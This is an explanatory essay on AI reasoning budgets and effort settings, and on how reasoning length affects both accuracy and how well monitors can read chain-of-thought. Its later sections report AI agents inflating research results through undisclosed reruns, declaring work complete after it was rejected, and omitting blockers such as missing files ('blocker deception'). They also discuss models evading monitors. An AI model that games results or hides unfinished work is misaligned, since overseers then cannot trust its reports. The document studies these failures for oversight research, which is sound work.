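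All of this reasoning happens in one context, which holds the whole question, everything the user has said and every earlier step. No information is lost in handovers, as much of it was in the Project Euler relay. But the model's early mistakes also stay in the context, as do misleading hints like the planted clue in the arithmetic experiments, and they can affect later steps. The overseer gets one long text that isn't divided into separate questions and answers, as the work in a tree is.

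### Caps, effort settings and trained policies

The simplest budget is the same token cap for every question. When the model reaches the cap, the software can either stop it without an answer or end the reasoning and make the model answer from what it has written so far, as in the 2023 faithfulness tests. Developers can also tell the model its limit, but this gives them less control. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found only a modest correlation between the budgets they requested and the amount of reasoning they got.

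Many products offer an effort setting instead, such as "high" or "max". The user fixes the level, but the model still varies the length of its reasoning from question to question. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) compared the settings of several OpenAI models by asking each for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. The table gives the cost of each drawing and a token count estimated from the price of output. The count includes the code for the drawing.

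| Model | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 18.37¢ (3,700 tokens) | 33.85¢ (6,800) | 63.21¢ (12,600) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 11.55¢ (2,900) | 17.70¢ (4,400) | 88.71¢ (22,200) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.41¢ (2,400) | 6.74¢ (6,700) | 13.69¢ (13,700) |

Going from "high" to "max" multiplied GPT-6.2 Astra's output by almost eight, compared with a little over three for its predecessor. The comparison uses single drawings, so chance may explain some of the difference. Still, an overseer who knows only the name of the setting can't tell how much reasoning to expect.

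Developers can also train a model to choose its own reasoning length, as in the work on constrained policies described at the start. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) gives a small example with models that answer questions about sound. Before training, accuracy fell sharply as reasoning got longer. After training with rewards for good reasoning steps, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, reached at only about 35 to 40 tokens. Reasoning this short is good for speed and accuracy, but it gives an overseer only about two sentences to check.

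### When longer reasoning gives worse answers

Developers sell longer reasoning because it generally makes models more accurate. Gema and colleagues looked for exceptions. Their simplest questions had the form "You have an apple and an orange. How many fruits do you have?" The answer was always two, but they inserted one to five distractions, either statements about probability or snippets of Python code. There were 2,500 questions with each type of distraction.

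"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" varied the length of reasoning in two ways. The first set a budget, using phrases such as "think harder" and a number of tokens, or the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's models. The second mentioned no budget, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning.

| Distraction and who set the length | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
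|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, researchers | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Stable | No large fall |
| Probability, model | Similar fall | Fell slightly | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions |
| Python, researchers | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Rose | No significant change |
| Python, model | Smaller fall | Rose with one distraction, unclear with more | No significant change |

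Only the rows where the researchers set the reasoning length test the effect of a budget. The most striking figure, DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30%, comes from comparing answers whose length the researchers did not set. Ranking answers to the same question by length removes differences in difficulty between questions, but a run can still be long because it has already gone wrong. R1 showed no such fall when the researchers controlled the budget. Claude Opus 4 got worse under both methods, which is much stronger evidence that the extra reasoning itself did harm.

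The same caution applies to the study's logic puzzles, in which each clue rules out some possibilities. When the models chose the length of their answers, most did worse in the longer ones. With set budgets, some improved and others showed no clear trend. Longer reasoning did not hurt performance on standard arithmetic tests.

The written reasoning on the counting questions suggests that models got distracted, considered the simple answer partway through, then went back to the distractions and ended up wrong. They seemed to try to use every piece of information in the prompt. Forcing an early answer at the right moment would have helped, but someone would have to know when that was. In a question tree, a copy of the model that saw only the apple and the orange couldn't have made this mistake, though whoever wrote its subquestion would first have had to recognize that the other information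 was irrelevant.

A familiar-looking question can also mislead a model. When Gema and colleagues worded the counting task like a famous paradox, o3 did better in the set-budget runs when the question contained more distractions. They think o3 treated the familiar wording as a sign of a difficult problem, and that the added distractions made the wording harder to recognize. A model that sets its own budget could be misled in the same way.

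When models reasoned longer about predicting students' grades, they shifted from sensible first guesses toward features that seemed relevant but weren't. Giving them a few worked examples largely fixed this. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date, but a developer who measures accuracy at only one budget can still miss a failure that appears at another.

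### How to measure monitorability

The length of a model's reasoning matters for *monitorability* as well as accuracy. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can predict something about a model's behavior, such as whether it used a hint or cheated on a test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, to measure it. In some, researchers change one thing, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must find the reason for the changed answer in the chain of thought. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a math problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor must identify which one the model used. In the rest, the monitor must predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program games its tests.

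The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and flags 10% of honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging runs by coin flip scores 0.25. Flagging everything scores zero, and so does flagging nothing, even if cheating is so rare that flagging nothing would be 99% accurate.

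Tests that use hints need an adjustment, because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and 21 of 30 with it. The hint raises the rate from 0.2 to 0.7, so it accounts for about 71% of the hinted answers in the runs with the hint (0.5/0.7). The model would have given the other 29% anyway, so its reasoning in those runs need not mention the hint.

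OpenAI initially kept every problem where the measured effect was above zero. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that this was a mistake, because even when a hint does nothing, chance makes its effect look positive about half the time. The monitor then loses points for failing to find an influence that doesn't exist. The new method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is clearly real and the other 40% to calculate the score. This removed an apparent drop in monitorability late in one training run, when the model had mostly stopped doing what the test was meant to detect.

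A monitorable chain of thought doesn't have to be completely faithful. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor can fill in that step and still follow the work. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) take a different approach. They have a model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning (*legibility*) and whether it contains everything the person would need to reach the same answer (*coverage*). A very short chain of thought can be perfectly legible but have poor coverage. They found high legibility and coverage in several leading models on hard benchmarks, but they warn that the ratings don't replace tests with models that are trying to evade a monitor.

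### Longer reasoning is easier to monitor

OpenAI found that monitorability improved as models reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, a monitor given the chain of thought did much better than one given only actions and final answers. The researchers set the effort levels themselves, so this is an experiment on budgets, whereas Gema and colleagues compared answers ranked by length. The tests with hints used the older method for handling chance effects, so the size of their trend is less certain. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues plotted scores for the newer GPT-5.4 against reasoning length, using problems that others can now download and run.

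The trend has at least two possible explanations. More text gives the monitor more chances to find something relevant. A model may also have less control over a long chain of thought, since in separate tests OpenAI found that models got worse at following instructions about how to shape their reasoning when asked to reason for longer. Longer reasoning doesn't always make a model easy to monitor, though. OpenAI found very low monitorability on a test of whether models change their moral judgments to please the user.

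Model size also matters, because a larger model does more computation for each token and can therefore do more of its work without writing it down. OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of initial training computation and compared them on math, science and programming at various effort levels. A developer could generally get reasoning that was much easier to monitor, with slightly lower capability, by running a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large one at low effort. OpenAI calls this loss of capability the *monitorability tax*. Its size is uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

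Willison's drawings give a rough idea of the extra computing cost. GPT-6.2 Sol at "max" cost 13.69 cents, about 19% more than GPT-6.2 Astra at "high", and wrote almost five times as many tokens. A monitor also has to read those tokens, which at GPT-6.2 Astra's input price would cost about 11 cents for Sol's output and 2 cents for Astra's. With reading included, Sol costs about 78% more despite its lower price per token, excluding any reasoning by the monitor. Nobody measured monitorability or matched quality on these drawings, so the example shows only how the costs add up. The user also has to wait longer.

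Newer models may be reversing some of this progress. In September 2026, The Stack, a technology news site, quoted OpenAI's Micah Carroll as calling GPT-6 "an important decrease in monitorability", especially in tests where the model tries to evade monitors. An outside review also found the raw reasoning of GPT-6 Astra "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret." If a model does the same work in fewer tokens, comparing token counts alone won't show the change. Outside overseers may see even less, since up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

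### What models report when the work falls short

Limits could also affect a model's honesty. A model that is running out of budget might rush, or fail to mention what it didn't finish, like the reply about iron supplements that didn't mention the unread third study. In several recent cases, models gave misleading accounts of incomplete or unsuccessful work, though none of these cases shows that a limit was the cause.

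The most detailed account is *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither model had seen. The best method, from GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training. Both models then inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measurements. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns.

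The problem here was too much budget. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of 10 runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points, and the best of 50 by about 2.2. A useless method can look better simply because more computing time is left over for reruns. A smaller budget would have allowed fewer reruns, though it might have encouraged other shortcuts. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. The researchers had to check every result themselves, so the agents' reports saved them little work on verification.

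R&D World describes a research trial in which two agents could check their remaining tokens, computing budget and time at any point. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. The other spent its full $3,000 in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours it could not use. The first agent hadn't run out of anything, so agents don't always stop early because their budget is nearly empty. Knowing the limits also didn't stop either agent from planning badly.

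Two further reports describe similar behavior in less detail. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a research paper with a chain of six agents. Three of the attempts failed. One recurring problem was "implementation drift under execution pressure", where the work moved away from the plan as the plan became difficult to carry out. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained of tasks ending too soon. OpenAI responded that some of the testers had missed last-minute improvements.

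Models also fail to report obstacles unrelated to a budget. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes two tests in which the new models more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

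OpenAI also advertises that the new models use fewer output tokens. This doesn't show that shorter output caused the missing caveats, because the models being compared differ in many other ways. A direct test would give the same model the same job at several budgets, some too small to finish it. Researchers would remove a file the job needs in half the runs, and tell the model its limit in half. They could then compare each final report with the log of what the model did. If omissions rose as the budget shrank, and rose most when the model was told its limit, that would be good evidence that models hide unfinished work when their budget is tight.

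The closest experiment so far is OpenAI's work on follow-up questions. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it something like "Did you do something sketchy?", with its earlier reasoning still in the context. Showing the monitor the model's chain of thought from the follow-up improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was at low effort. Showing only the model's reply helped less, which OpenAI takes to mean that the models weren't forthcoming with the user. The experiment varies the thinking budget, and its results suggest that a model reasoning at low effort leaves out information it can still supply later. But it doesn't test whether a model near its limit claims to have finished.

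### Who should choose the effort

An adaptive budget helps the overseer as well as the user. A fixed budget long enough for hard problems wastes computation on easy ones, and with some models it makes the answers worse. A model that thinks longer on hard questions also writes the most where mistakes are most likely. Its written reasoning should be more faithful there too, because models need that reasoning most on hard questions. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI suggested that the risk of hidden reasoning might be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

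A question that looks easy can still be important. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The question looks routine, so the model writes 40 tokens and answers yes. If that answer is wrong, the monitor sees only a short, ordinary chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it. A long, confused one might have shown uncertainty about an interaction.

This may not show up in the average length. A model that averages 2,000 tokens over 100 questions could use 2,000 on every question, or 15,500 on each of ten difficult puzzles and 500 on each of the other 90. If the medicine question is among the 90, the overseer gets 500 tokens of reasoning on it instead of 2,000. Training that limits only average length doesn't discourage this, because it rewards the model for using tokens where they raise measured accuracy most.

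The problem may get worse as models improve. More of the important questions will become easy for them, so a policy that matches effort to difficulty will leave less written reasoning on those questions. OpenAI also warns that limiting length during training may lead models to reason less. Its two large training runs showed no meaningful loss of monitorability overall, but two runs can't rule out a loss in larger ones.

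An overseer also has no independent measure of how much reasoning was enough. In the debate protocol whose resource use depends on the question, the opponent can calculate from the argument how much checking it needs. Moonshot's trained orchestrator at least leaves a record of how many subagents it started and the prompts it sent them. A short chain of thought looks the same whether the question was easy or the model missed something. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor in tests where people raised the effort, but a model that sets its own reasoning length may not write more in the cases where the overseer would learn the most.

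Using a minimum reasoning length as a safeguard on important questions could backfire. A model can reach the minimum by repeating itself, which adds tokens without adding coverage, and the counting experiments show that forced extra thinking can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A better arrangement would let the model choose its effort for the original answer and let an overseer decide when to ask for more. The overseer could pick out questions by subject, such as medicine or payments, add a random sample of the rest, and ask the model follow-up questions at high effort. The original answer would stay on record, so any harm from the longer reasoning would show up as a changed answer. Only the chosen questions would need extra computation. OpenAI's results on follow-up questions are preliminary, though, and nobody has yet shown that they catch mistakes a model made because it thought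 too little.
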